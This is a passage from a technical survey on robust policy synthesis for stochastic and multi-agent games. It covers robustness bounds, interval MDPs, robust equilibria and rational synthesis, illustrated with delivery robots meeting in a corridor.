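For any positive e, the bound 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ approaches 1 as H grows, so it doesn't help with a specification like "always eventually reach the charger". *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) gives a bound that doesn't depend on the number of steps. A parity objective assigns each state a whole number, and the agent wins if the smallest number that recurs forever is even. Parity objectives can express every LTL specification, once the model has extra states to track progress. The other player is an opponent that may use any policy, so the guarantee already covers a change of partner, and only the transition probabilities can differ from the model.

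Chatterjee's condition is structural equivalence. Two games are structurally equivalent if they have the same states and actions and every transition distribution has the same support, meaning the same set of next states with a probability above zero. Let |S| be the number of states, dist the largest difference between corresponding transition probabilities, and η the smallest positive transition probability in the first game. The theorem bounds the difference between the two values, which are the highest probabilities of winning that the agent can guarantee:

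|value₁ − value₂| ≤ (1 + dist/η)^(2|S|) − 1

The proof uses an old result about Markov chains. The probability of leaving a set of states through a particular exit is a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, each of degree at most |S| and with no negative coefficients. If every transition probability changes by a factor of at most 1 + r, each polynomial changes by a factor of at most (1 + r)^|S|, and their ratio by a factor of at most (1 + r)^(2|S|). Chatterjee converts differences between probabilities into factors by dividing by η. This is valid only if η is the smallest positive probability in both games, since a transition may be rarer in the second one. An example in the paper's appendix accounts for this by using η minus the difference.

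The bound implies continuity, meaning that the change in value shrinks to zero as the differences in probabilities do. It is less useful as a margin for an actual policy. With 10 states, η = 0.1 and a difference of 0.001, the bound only guarantees that the value changes by no more than 0.22. With 1,000 states and the same η, it guarantees a change of at most 0.05 only if no probability is off by more than about 0.0000024.

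Any such bound must grow to some extent with the number of states. Chatterjee's example is a random walk on a line of 2n + 1 states that starts in the middle and stops at either end. If each step is equally likely to go left or right, the walk ends on the left with probability 0.5. Raising the probability of each left step by a small ε raises this by about nε. With 21 states and ε = 0.01, the true change is 0.10, while the bound is about 1.3, even though a probability can't change by more than 1.

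Continuity of the value doesn't guarantee that the policy already in use remains good. For turn-based games, in which only one player chooses in each state, Chatterjee proves that if all the probabilities are close enough, any optimal policy for the original game that depends only on the current state and doesn't randomise stays within a chosen tolerance of the best in the changed game. The probabilities must again be very close, within about 0.00006 for 10 states, η = 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.05. The theorem doesn't extend to games in which both players choose at once, because an optimal policy may not exist and a nearly optimal one may need randomisation and unlimited memory.

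### One missing transition

Without structural equivalence, an arbitrarily small change in transition probabilities can reduce a guarantee from 1 to 0. Suppose a chain has a safe state and a failed state, and in the model it never leaves the safe state. The probability of staying safe for ever is then 1. If the real chain leaves the safe state with probability ε at each step and never returns, that probability is 0 for every positive ε. Chatterjee gives the same example with the second state as the goal, so the value jumps from 0 to 1.

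With a finite horizon, the change is gradual, but it can still be large. At ε = 0.001, the chain fails within 20 steps with probability 0.02 and within 1,000 steps with probability 0.63. A robot that takes one step per second completes 1,000 steps in under 17 minutes.

If the model had included the transition at 0.001, the infinite-horizon answer would have been 0, and correcting the figure to 0.002 would not have changed it. More generally, Chatterjee cites an earlier result that structurally equivalent games have the same set of states with value 1. A guarantee of probability 1 is therefore far more durable than one like 0.95. For instance, the robot that waits at the mouth of the corridor would still deliver with probability 1 if its partner's chance of yielding were only 0.01, and would fail only if that chance dropped to 0.

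Chatterjee argues that assuming equal supports is often realistic because designers typically know which variables an action can affect and are unsure only of the probabilities. This is plausible when a designer writes down the transitions from knowledge of the machinery, but much less so when the transitions are learned from a small sample, which can easily miss a rare outcome. The assumption can also fail when a partner's deterministic policy is built into the model's transition probabilities. The partner's other actions then have probability zero, so any change in its policy may introduce new transitions.

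Adding a blanket error margin can also change the supports. In an example from *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), two companies decide whether to treat their wastewater before releasing it into a river. In the original model, if both release untreated water while the river is clean, its quality always drops to normal. Once every probability may vary by 0.05, there is a small chance that the quality drops straight to low.

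Before relying on a guarantee with no deadline, the designer should check whether each transition with probability zero in the model is truly impossible. If one is merely rare, adding it to the model with a small positive probability restores equal supports. But the value of staying safe for ever may then be 0, in which case the designer has to state a deadline and give a weaker guarantee.

### Whether one policy can serve every nearby game

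Continuity of the value means only that each game close to the model has some policy that does nearly as well. A designer who doesn't know the true probabilities needs a single policy that does nearly as well in all of those games.

For a task with a fixed number of steps, the total-variation bound limits how much a guarantee can change. If no event's probability changes by more than B, the guarantee of a policy that was optimal in the model falls by at most B, and the best achievable guarantee rises by at most B. The old policy is therefore within 2B of the best. Chatterjee's theorem bounds the change for turn-based parity games with equal supports.

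For games where both players move simultaneously and care about their long-run average payoff, the question is open. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, mainly studies imprecise time preferences, meaning uncertainty about how much less a player values later payoffs than earlier ones. Neyman proves that in every finite zero-sum game, a single policy can be nearly optimal across a small range of these preferences, although it may have to depend on the history of play.

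Eilon Solan proved in 2003 that if a sequence of games approaches a given game without introducing new transitions, their long-run values approach its value. But the theorem allows the nearly optimal policies, and the number of steps before their guarantees take effect, to differ for each game in the sequence. It is an open problem whether the same policies and number of steps can work for all games with close enough transition probabilities. A designer who needs such a policy for a particular model can instead specify the range of probabilities in advance and synthesise against all of it.

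## Synthesising against a range of environments

Robust synthesis replaces the single estimate of each transition probability with a set of possible values and computes a policy whose guarantee holds for all of them. In the corridor, the designer no longer has to show that the other robot yields with probability 0.95, only that the true probability lies within a stated range.

Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, define a robust MDP as an MDP whose transition function may be any member of an uncertainty set. They describe the problem as a game between the agent, which picks actions, and an adversary called nature, which picks the member of the set that is worst for the agent. Nature is not another robot but a stand-in for the designer's ignorance of the probabilities. For the task of reaching a goal, the robust value is

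max over policies π of min over P in the uncertainty set of Pr(π reaches the goal under P)

A common choice is the interval MDP, which gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound. Nature may choose any numbers within the bounds that add up to 1.

Suppose the designer believes that the other robot yields with a probability in [0.85, 0.99]. If the delivery robot enters the corridor, its worst-case probability of success is 0.85. The detour succeeds with probability 0.90 regardless of the yield probability, so the robust policy takes the detour. With the narrower range [0.92, 0.98], the worst case for entering is 0.92, so the robust policy enters. A designer who used the midpoints, 0.92 and 0.95, would have sent the robot into the corridor in both cases.

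The replacement robot, which yields with probability 0.70, is outside both ranges. The first policy still delivers with probability 0.90 because it never uses the corridor, but the second delivers with probability 0.70. An interval of [0, 1] would cover every partner, but the corridor's worst-case delivery probability would then be 0, as in the zero-sum game. With the old partner, synthesising against the range [0.85, 0.99] lowers the delivery probability by 0.05, as the zero-sum model does.

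### Finding the worst probabilities

Value iteration needs only one change to handle uncertainty sets:

x(s) ← max over actions a of min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · x(s′), summed over next states s′

Here U(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions that nature can choose from after action a in state s. When this set is defined by probability intervals, the solver can find the minimum by sorting the next states by value. It gives every next state its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability in order from the lowest value, filling each state to its upper bound before moving to the next.

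For example, suppose a robot that enters a crossing can get stuck, be delayed or get through:

| Next state | Value | Interval | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 0 | [0.05, 0.20] | 0.20 |
| Delayed | 0.6 | [0.10, 0.30] | 0.20 |
| Through | 1 | [0.60, 0.80] | 0.60 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 to assign. The worst case assigns 0.15 of this to "stuck" and the other 0.10 to "delayed", giving a value of 0.20 × 0.6 + 0.60 × 1 = 0.72. Taking the worst end of each interval would give probabilities that add up to 1.10.

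Uncertainty sets can have other shapes. A designer might allow every distribution within a given total variation distance of the estimate, which limits the overall error instead of the error in each entry. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) classes both intervals and these sets as polytopic. Polytopic sets have flat sides, so a worst-case distribution can always be found at a corner.

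### Intervals from data

The designer can compute an interval from observations. By Hoeffding's inequality, after n independent observations the true probability is within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the observed frequency, with confidence 1 − δ. Suppose the other robot yielded in 190 of 200 recorded meetings. At 95% confidence the margin is 0.096, so the interval is [0.854, 1] and the robust policy takes the detour. If the robot kept yielding in 95% of meetings, the designer would need 738 meetings in total to raise the lower end above 0.90.

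Hoeffding's inequality gives loose bounds for probabilities close to 0 or 1. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, is about [0.91, 0.98] for the same 200 meetings. With this interval, the robust policy enters the corridor, with a guarantee of 0.91. Since the same data can lead to either policy, the designer should choose the statistical method before seeing which policy each method produces.

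In a larger model, all the intervals must be correct at once. A simple way to ensure this is to divide the permitted probability of error equally among them. With 1,000 intervals and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval needs a confidence of 99.995%. For a margin of 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality requires 2,120 observations per interval instead of 738.

A promise based on such intervals includes two probabilities. In the corridor, the designer can say with 95% confidence that the robot delivers with probability at least 0.91. The 95% is how often the method produces an interval that contains the true value. The method assumes that the recorded meetings were independent and involved the same partner that the robot will meet in use. Collecting more data about that partner narrows the interval but doesn't extend the promise to a new one.

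### Probabilities that change during a run

Nature may be static, picking one distribution for each state and action and keeping to it, or dynamic, choosing again at every step. Suilen and colleagues explain that both versions give the same value if the intervals are independent of each other and the task has no deadline. The worst distribution is the one that leads to the least valuable next states, and without a deadline a state's value doesn't depend on the time, so a dynamic nature gains nothing by varying its choice. The designer's guarantee therefore also covers probabilities that drift during a run, as long as they stay within their intervals.

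The probabilities must stay within their intervals after every possible history. Suppose a partner yields at every meeting on 95% of days and at none on the rest. This violates an interval of [0.92, 0.98] for the probability of yielding, because after one refusal that probability is 0 for the rest of the day.

When a task has a deadline, nature's worst choice for the robot depends on the time left. Suppose an action can lead either to a slow ramp, which always reaches the goal in three steps, or to a lift, which reaches it in one step with probability 0.5 and otherwise breaks down. The lift is worse for the robot with three steps left, but the ramp is worse with two because it takes too long. For tasks with a deadline, He and Parker let nature choose again at each step, so their guarantees hold for both fixed and changing probabilities.

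### A partner that always keeps to one side

The robust update lets nature choose separately for every state and action. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call an uncertainty set sa-rectangular if it contains every combination of these individually allowed choices. Rectangularity lets a solver work on one state at a time, but it can add combinations that no real partner would produce.

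Suppose the delivery robot meets another robot head-on twice during a delivery. At each meeting, the robots pass if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. Otherwise they block each other and the delivery fails. The other robot always keeps left or always keeps right, but the designer doesn't know which. What probability of passing twice can the delivery robot guarantee?

If the designer models the partner as independent intervals for each action, the worst-case probability of success is 0. Keeping left and keeping right each succeed with a probability in [0, 1], and nature can set both probabilities to 0. This describes a partner that is always on the wrong side, and no policy can succeed against it.

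The designer could instead model the partner as an opponent that chooses a side afresh at each meeting, at the same time as the delivery robot. If keeping left succeeds with probability p, keeping right succeeds with probability 1 − p. By tossing a coin, the delivery robot passes each meeting with probability 1/2 and both with probability 1/4. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), use an example with the same pair of probabilities. Here nature's choices are linked within each state but independent between states, which is called s-rectangularity. The 1/4 guarantee also requires that nature can't see the robot's action before choosing, an assumption that Suilen and colleagues say researchers often leave implicit. If the partner could react to the side the robot picked, the guarantee would be 0 again.

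The real partner's side is unknown but constant, so the delivery robot can guarantee a probability of 1/2 of passing at both meetings. It tosses a coin to choose a side before the first meeting and keeps to that side at the second. If it passes the first time, it will pass again. No policy can do better, because the first choice is a guess. The robot has to remember which side it took, since tossing a new coin at the second meeting would bring the probability back down to 1/4.

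This works only if the partner keeps to the same side at both meetings. A constant probability of keeping left isn't enough, because if that probability is unknown, it could be 1/2, and then every policy has a 1/4 chance of passing the partner both times.

The uncertainty set for the constant partner is not rectangular, because the partner's side at the first meeting determines its side at the second. He and Parker warn that computing values for non-rectangular sets is often intractable, even with a single agent. Designers therefore often accept a weaker guarantee to make the problem solvable.

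### Games with interval probabilities

Robust MDPs don't model a partner's decisions separately, so the designer has to express them as uncertain transition probabilities. The interval concurrent stochastic games of He and Parker represent decisions separately from this uncertainty, and give each joint action an interval for the probability of every next state. A zero-sum guarantee then holds for any opponent policy and any probabilities within the intervals.

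In the zero-sum version, nature sides with the opponent. For the probability of reaching a goal, the robust Bellman equation for each state s outside the goal is

V(s) = max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of Σ σ₁(a) · σ₂(b) · [min over p in U(s, a, b) of Σ p(s′) · V(s′)]

The outer sum runs over joint actions (a, b) and the inner one over next states s′. The agent picks its action using the probabilities in σ₁, and the opponent uses those in σ₂. As in ordinary value iteration, the solver updates these states over and over, in three steps:

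1. For each joint action, it finds the worst next-state distribution by sorting and filling, and computes the expected value.
2. It enters these values in a matrix, with a row for each of the agent's actions and a column for each of the opponent's.
3. It solves the matrix game by linear programming. The result is the state's new value, along with the probabilities with which the agent should choose its actions.

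Take the robot that must leave through one of two doors while an opponent blocks one. Suppose the doors sometimes jam. When it isn't blocked, door A opens with a probability in [0.80, 0.95] and door B with one in [0.60, 0.90]. The first two steps give this matrix:

| | Opponent blocks A | Opponent blocks B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tries A | 0 | 0.80 |
| Robot tries B | 0.60 | 0 |

The best policy tries door A with probability 0.43 and gets out with probability at least 0.34. It uses the more reliable door less often because the opponent has more reason to block it. A policy based on the midpoints of the intervals would try door A with probability 0.46 and would guarantee escape with probability only 0.32 over the same range.

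To prove that the method is correct, He and Parker add an extra state after each joint action, where nature picks the distribution. Nature and the opponent have the same objective, so one player can make both their choices. This gives an ordinary concurrent game with the same value, which the solver never has to build. They also prove that the value is the same whether nature chooses before or after the players. The agent therefore has a single policy that guarantees, in every game in the range, at least the value of the worst one. This result relies on the intervals being independent. If they are not, such a policy may not exist. For example, with the partner that always keeps to one side, the delivery robot could pass twice with certainty if it knew the side, but without knowing, it can guarantee only a probability of 1/2.

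He and Parker require every transition with a positive upper bound to have a positive lower bound too. All the games in the range then have the same supports, which makes them structurally equivalent. The states that can never reach the goal are therefore the same in every game, so the solver can identify them in advance. The interval [0.854, 1] for yielding breaks the rule, because a yielding probability of 1 means the other robot never refuses. Lowering the upper end slightly fixes this without changing the guarantee. If the designer adds a rare outcome that never appeared in the data, its positive lower bound has to come from another source.

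He and Parker extended PRISM-games, a model checker for stochastic games, and tested it on existing benchmarks in which they let every probability other than 0 and 1 vary by a fixed amount, usually 0.01 either way. Solving zero-sum games took at most about twice as long as with exact probabilities, including for models with over 2 million states. One of the largest, a model of the Aloha protocol for sharing a radio channel, finished sooner because its values settled after 327 rounds instead of 343. Running time depended more on the number of actions than on the number of states.

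Small uncertainties reduced the guarantees. In one benchmark, a robot must cross a grid within a fixed number of steps without colliding, while another robot works against it. On the smallest grid, with a limit of 4 steps, the guaranteed probability of success fell from 0.81 to 0.77. On a larger grid, with a limit of 12 steps, it fell from 0.52 to 0.42.

For tasks without a deadline, the solver stops when the values barely change from one round to the next. He and Parker note that this test doesn't guarantee any particular error bound, a problem that already affects ordinary MDPs. A designer who needs a firm bound therefore shouldn't rely on the last digits of the result.

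### When no equilibrium survives every model

If the agents have different goals that aren't directly opposed, He and Parker look for a robust Nash equilibrium. This is a set of policies, one for each agent, that forms a Nash equilibrium in every game the intervals allow.

A robust equilibrium may not exist, even if every individual game has an equilibrium. In an example by He and Parker, one player chooses between two actions that reach its target with unknown probabilities p and q. If p could be either larger or smaller than q, neither action is best in every game, and any mixture is worse than the better action whenever p and q differ.

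The corridor with the range [0.85, 0.99] has the same problem. A delivery robot that enters would gain by switching to the detour if the other robot yields with probability 0.85, and one that takes the detour would gain by switching to the corridor if that probability is 0.99. So there is no robust equilibrium, although the robust value of 0.90 is well defined. With the range [0.92, 0.98], entering is best at every probability in the range, so a robust equilibrium exists.

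The designer can also accept an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than ε by changing its policy. For the wider range, the smallest possible ε is about 0.032, which the delivery robot achieves by entering with probability 0.64. That policy guarantees a delivery probability of only 0.87, compared with 0.90 for always taking the detour. A robust equilibrium limits how much an agent could gain by changing its policy in each model, while the zero-sum approach maximises the agent's result in the worst model.

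When there are several robust equilibria, He and Parker choose the one with the highest worst-case total for the two players. They model nature as a third player that tries to minimise this total. In each state, the solver finds the equilibria under nature's worst probabilities, then computes how much either player could gain by deviating from each one if nature chose the probabilities that favour the deviation. If the gain exceeds ε, the solver discards the equilibrium. If none is left, it stops without a policy.

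This search can be very slow. In one case, two robots cross a grid, and the solver maximises the sum of their probabilities of arriving within 12 steps without colliding, which can be at most 2. The model has 20,450 states. Adding intervals increased the running time from 8.55 to 2,895.60 seconds (about 48 minutes) and reduced the sum from 0.49 to 0.40. The guarantee applies only to the sum. The probabilities reported for the individual robots come from the model that gives the lowest sum, and either robot could do worse in another model.

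The slowdown varies widely. A game about sharing a communication channel took 577.60 seconds to solve with exact probabilities and 614.46 with intervals. The largest nonzero-sum game solved within the two-hour limit had about 0.4 million states. In another version of the robot benchmark, where the aim was to minimise the robots' total expected cost of reaching their goals, an uncertainty of 0.01 was enough to leave no robust equilibrium. A designer who can accept the lower guarantee of a zero-sum model avoids both the slowdown and the risk of getting no policy.

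### Coalitions and shared parameters

He and Parker assume that every agent sees the whole state and that all the intervals are independent. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* drops both assumptions. It uses a logic for statements about coalitions, such as "these buildings can ensure, with probability at least 0.8, that none of them ever runs low on energy". The coalition must succeed whatever the agents outside it do. Each member sees only its own observations and has a limited number of memory states. Memory states are more useful than a record of the last few observations. If an agent sees a red or blue signal and then waits for an unpredictable time, two memory states are enough to recall the colour, but a record of any fixed length might lose it.

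The probabilities can vary independently within a margin or depend on shared parameters. In the example of two companies that release wastewater into a river, suppose only one company treats its water. Starting from normal, the river's quality becomes high with probability 0.5 + x, and then stays high with probability 0.75 − x, where x is the same unknown number between 0 and 0.25. The probability that the quality is high after both steps is

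(0.5 + x)(0.75 − x) ≥ 0.375

Two independent intervals would allow both factors to fall to 0.5 at once, which would lower the guarantee to 0.25. With the shared parameter, when one probability is low, the other is high.

Robustness in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* requires a formula to be true for each allowed set of probabilities separately. This is a problem for anyone who wants to build a policy, because the coalition may need a different one for each set. For the partner that always keeps to one side, the designer can write p for the probability that it keeps left and add the constraint p(1 − p) = 0, so p is either 0 or 1. The statement "the delivery robot can pass twice with probability 1" then counts as robustly true because a suitable policy exists for each value of p, even though no single policy can guarantee passing twice with probability above 1/2.

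*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* proves that algorithms exist for agents with limited memory and gives upper bounds on their complexity, but it has no implementation. When agents have unlimited memory and partial observation, no algorithm can decide every case. Computing the largest perturbation that a given policy can tolerate would be especially useful to a designer, but this remains future work.

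### One policy for a list of environments

Sometimes the designer can list the possible environments, for instance one for each type of partner. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for one policy that reaches a required value in every environment on a finite list. The designer can also restrict the form of the policy, for example by requiring it to fit in a small decision tree or to use only certain observations.

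There are far too many possible policies to try them all. The method therefore uses a logic solver to fix some of a policy's choices, and a probabilistic model checker to compute the best value that any policy with those choices could achieve. If this value is below the requirement, the solver rules out all those policies. Once every choice is fixed, the method looks for an environment in which the policy fails, and rules the policy out if it finds one. It continues until it finds a policy that meets the requirement in every environment, or until it has ruled out every policy and so proved that none does.

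| | He and Parker | *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* | Heck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible models | Independent intervals | Independent margins or shared parameters | A finite list |
| Other agents | One opponent or a second player with its own goal | Any number outside the coalition | Part of each environment |
| Observation | Full | Partial | Full or partial |
| One policy for all models | Yes | Not required | Yes |
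| Working tool | Yes | No | Yes |

Heck and colleagues search for policies that don't randomise, which is a limitation when the partner always keeps to one side and the robot doesn't know which. Any fixed first choice fails against one of the two types of partner, so the method would find no policy that guarantees a success probability above 0, although a coin toss guarantees 1/2. If a blocked robot could back up and try again, it wouldn't need to randomise. It could start on the left, switch if blocked, and remember which side worked.

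In one benchmark, a robot has to collect four rocks on a 6×6 grid without knowing where they are, and each environment places the rocks differently. An earlier algorithm had failed to find a single policy that works in every environment, although its developers knew that one existed. The new method found one that fits in a decision tree with five nodes. The robot slips to the left of its intended direction 10% of the time, and the policy uses this to spiral through the grid until it has visited every cell.

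Heck and colleagues tested the method on 372 problems with a limit of 30 minutes each, and it solved 262. When a single small decision tree had to work in every environment, the method solved 77 of 112 problems, while a direct encoding for a general-purpose solver solved 24. When the policy had to work in every environment but did not have to be a decision tree, the method solved 43 of 82. An extended version of PAYNT, an existing tool, also solved 43, but each solved 16 that the other did not.

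## Assuming that the other agents are rational

A policy that has to succeed against everything the other agents could do may do very little. Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, gives the example of a self-driving car that must above all avoid killing anyone and should, if possible, reach its destination. If every other driver might conspire to kill the passenger, the best policy is to keep the car locked in a garage. But real drivers want to reach their own destinations without crashing. If the designer assumes that they pursue these goals, the policy has fewer behaviours to cover, and more specifications become realisable.

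*Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) introduced this approach with an example of two agents on a file-sharing network. A download works only if the other agent uploads in the same round. Each agent wants successful downloads infinitely often and gains nothing by uploading. No policy can guarantee this against a hostile partner, because the partner might never upload. But suppose one agent announces that it will play tit for tat, uploading in the first round and then copying what its partner did in the previous round. The partner now gets infinitely many downloads only if it uploads infinitely often, so by pursuing its own goal it also serves the other agent's.

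### Proposing everyone's policy or only one

Rational synthesis starts from a temporal-logic goal φ₀ for the system (the agent whose policy the designer controls), goals φ₁ to φₙ for the other agents, and a definition of equilibrium, usually Nash.

In the cooperative form, which Fisman and colleagues defined, the solver returns a policy for every agent. If all of them follow these policies, φ₀ must be true, and as long as the system keeps to its policy π₀, none of the others may gain by changing only its own. Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi (2016), in *Synthesis with rational environments*, consider this too optimistic in many settings. The others may prefer a different equilibrium that is just as good for them, and the designer may have no way to send them suggestions. In the non-cooperative form, the solver therefore returns only π₀, and φ₀ must be true in every equilibrium the others could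 reach:

- cooperative: ∃π₀ ∃π₁ … ∃πₙ (equilibrium given π₀ ∧ φ₀)
- non-cooperative: ∃π₀ ∀π₁ … ∀πₙ (equilibrium given π₀ → φ₀)

*Non-cooperative rational synthesis problem for probabilistic strategies* (2024) defines both forms for policies that randomise. The system's payoff must reach a threshold in at least one equilibrium in one form, and in every equilibrium in the other.

Kupferman and colleagues show the difference with a server that controls the downloads of two clients. The server can let a client download only if the other client uploaded in the previous step, and its goal is for both to upload infinitely often. In the cooperative form, the server allows every download the rule permits and suggests that the clients play tit for tat. This is a solution because neither client can gain by deviating. But under the same server policy, neither client ever uploading is also an equilibrium,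 since a client that uploads alone only helps the other, so the policy fails in the non-cooperative form.

### Unknown goals, limited effort and coalitions

Both forms assume that the designer knows the other agents' goals, that these agents optimise, and that they deviate only one at a time. The agents must also reach an equilibrium together, which in the cooperative form must be the one the designer proposed.

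Tit for tat gives a partner a reason to upload only while that partner wants more files. A designer can also underestimate how much agents will share. Sharing uses bandwidth and carries legal risk, and a user's own downloads don't depend on it, so it seems irrational. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) cites a study of the Gnutella network in which almost 70 percent of users shared nothing, but the top 1 percent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. Halpern suggests that these users may enjoy providing everyone else's music, in which case they are rational but have a goal that the designer's model leaves out.

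Yes-or-no goals cause a further problem. Kupferman and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot achieve its goal has no incentive to follow any particular policy. A robot that has already missed its deadline could block a corridor for the rest of the day without violating the equilibrium condition. To give such agents an incentive, Kupferman and colleagues also allow each agent to have several goals, with a numerical reward for each combination it achieves.

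The assumption that agents optimise ignores the effort of working out what is best. Halpern imagines a player who gets $10 for saying correctly whether a very large number is prime, loses $10 for a wrong answer and gets $1 for saying nothing. The only equilibrium is to give the right answer, but most people would take the dollar.

A Nash equilibrium can also rely on threats that no rational agent would carry out. In an example by Brice, two people get the chance to sign a document one after the other, and they earn money only if both sign. It is a Nash equilibrium for neither to sign, because neither can gain by signing alone. But this relies on the second person refusing even after the first has signed, when signing would earn them both money. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the policies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history. The designer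 then has fewer implausible behaviours to account for, but has to assume that the agents still optimise after somebody has made a mistake.

A Nash equilibrium also doesn't rule out agents gaining by deviating together. In one of Halpern's games, each player chooses 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, each gets 1. If exactly two players choose 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. In all other cases, everyone gets nothing. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium because a player who deviates alone gets nothing, but any two players can double their payoff by switching to 1 together. Brenguier (2016), in *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games*, notes that one person may control both a laptop and a phone that are modelled as separate agents. Similarly, a dispatcher with two robots can make them deviate together.

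### Two equilibria in one corridor

Even if the goals are known, everyone optimises and nobody forms a coalition, the agents may expect different equilibria. Suppose that the delivery robot and another robot reach opposite ends of a one-lane corridor and choose at the same time whether to go or yield. The one that goes gets 2 and the one that yields gets 1. If they choose alike, both get 0, because they either block each other or both wait. The delivery robot's payoff comes first:

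| | Other robot goes | Other robot yields |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot goes | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Delivery robot yields | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

One equilibrium is for the delivery robot to go and the other robot to yield, and another is the reverse. Suppose two companies each solve this game for their own robot. Both robots go if each solver returns the equilibrium in which its own robot goes, and both yield if each returns the equilibrium in which the other robot goes. In either case the policies fail at every meeting, even though both solvers worked correctly. A later section covers experiments on partners with incompatible conventions.

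In a third equilibrium, both robots randomise. If the other robot goes with probability p, the expected reward is 2(1 − p) for going and p for yielding. These are equal at p = 2/3, so both robots go with probability 2/3. They pass each other only if exactly one of them goes, which has probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9. If two companies both choose this equilibrium, their policies can't be mismatched, but their robots fail to pass each other with probability 5/9.

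Each robot's average payoff is then 2/3. The delivery robot can guarantee this average without assuming anything about its partner's goals. If it goes with probability 1/3, it gets 2/3 on average whether the other robot goes or yields.

| Delivery robot's policy | Payoff in its equilibrium | Payoff against the worst partner |
|---|---|---|
| Always go | 2 | 0 |
| Always yield | 1 | 0 |
| Go with probability 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
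| Go with probability 1/3 | Not part of an equilibrium | 2/3 |

Non-cooperative synthesis assumes that the other robot's designer knows the delivery robot's policy and responds to it. If the delivery robot always goes, the other robot's only best response is to yield, so "always go" guarantees 2 in every equilibrium that contains it. But if the other designer also runs non-cooperative synthesis, the synthesis returns "always go" for both robots, and they block each other every time.

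A shared signal solves the problem. Suppose a traffic light picks one robot at random at each meeting, and both robots can see which one it picks. If both obey, they always pass, each gets 1.5 on average, and neither can gain by disobeying. Halpern calls such a trusted third party a mediator. Under certain conditions, the agents can replace the mediator by exchanging messages.

The building's operator can also change the payoffs, for instance by fining westbound robots 3 whenever they go. Yielding is then best for a westbound robot whatever the other robot does, so only one equilibrium remains. This works only if the robot's owner cares about the fine. Kupferman and colleagues compare rational synthesis with mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested agents produce a desired outcome.

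### Equilibria that tolerate coalitions and faults

A designer can allow for coalitions by requiring a k-resilient equilibrium, which Brenguier defines as one where no coalition of k agents can raise the payoff of any of its members by deviating. In Halpern's game of zeros and ones, the equilibrium in which everyone chooses 0 is 1-resilient but not 2-resilient.

Resilience doesn't protect the agents that keep to their policies. In Halpern's example, n agents sit at a bargaining table. If they all stay, each gets 2. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Staying is k-resilient for every k, because nobody who leaves can get more than 1, but a single departure reduces the payoff of everyone who stays to 0. Suppose each agent leaves by mistake with an independent probability of 0.01. In a group of 100, the other 99 all stay with probability 0.37, so staying gives an agent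 only 0.74 on average, and it would do better to leave. At this error rate, leaving is the better choice in any group of 70 or more.

An equilibrium is t-immune if the remaining agents are no worse off when up to t agents deviate from it, for whatever reason. The bargaining equilibrium is not even 1-immune. A (k,t)-robust equilibrium is both k-resilient and t-immune, and an ordinary Nash equilibrium is (1,0)-robust. These conditions concern changes in the agents' behaviour, whereas He and Parker's robust Nash equilibria survive changes in transition probabilities.

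Halpern warns that for any other k and t, a (k,t)-robust equilibrium might not exist. The corridor game has no (1,1)-robust equilibrium. If the delivery robot goes and the other robot unexpectedly goes too, the delivery robot's payoff falls from 2 to 0. In the equilibrium where both randomise, its payoff falls from 2/3 to 1/3 if the other robot always goes.

A mediator can make robust equilibria possible. Halpern reports that n agents can replace the mediator by exchanging messages, without knowing each other's payoffs, if n > 3k + 3t. Guarding against one selfish deviator (k = 1) and one faulty agent (t = 1) therefore takes at least seven agents. With cryptography and a trusted system of public keys, n > k + t is enough, though agents may then gain slightly by deviating.

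Brenguier instead relaxes immunity with (k,t,r)-robust equilibria, in which deviations by t agents may lower the payoff of each of the others by up to r. The randomising equilibrium in the corridor is (1,1,1/3)-robust, while the other two equilibria require r = 2. A robot therefore loses least to a faulty partner in the randomising equilibrium, but there the robots usually fail even when neither is faulty. In the bargaining game r would have to be 2, the entire payoff, so the relaxed condition would offer no protection.

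Sometimes the rules of interaction have to change before any equilibrium is acceptable. Brenguier considers a file server with two slots for waiting clients. In one version, the server checks the second slot only when the first is empty, so the client in the first slot can keep reconnecting and never wait. In another, a new connection can overwrite the second slot, which lets one client displace the other. The most promising version checks both slots in turn and prevents the client in the first slot from also taking the second.

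Finding a robust equilibrium can be very hard. Brenguier studies games in which each agent maximises its long-run average payoff. If policies may both randomise and use memory, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a robust equilibrium exists, even for three agents with k = 1 and t = 0. For policies that don't randomise, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the size of the input, but may take exponential time.

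### Checking a policy against rational responses

A designer who already has a policy only needs to check that it does well enough in every equilibrium of the other agents, which is called rational verification. Brice studies this for turn-based games. The method builds the policy into the game, so that the system has no choices left, and then checks whether every equilibrium of the resulting game gives the system more than a required payoff.

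For parity objectives and long-run average payoffs, Brice shows that the problem is coNP-complete with either Nash or subgame-perfect equilibria. Every failing policy therefore has a short proof of failure that a program can check quickly, although finding one may take exponential time. In energy games, where an agent loses if a running total such as its battery charge falls below zero, no algorithm can decide every case.

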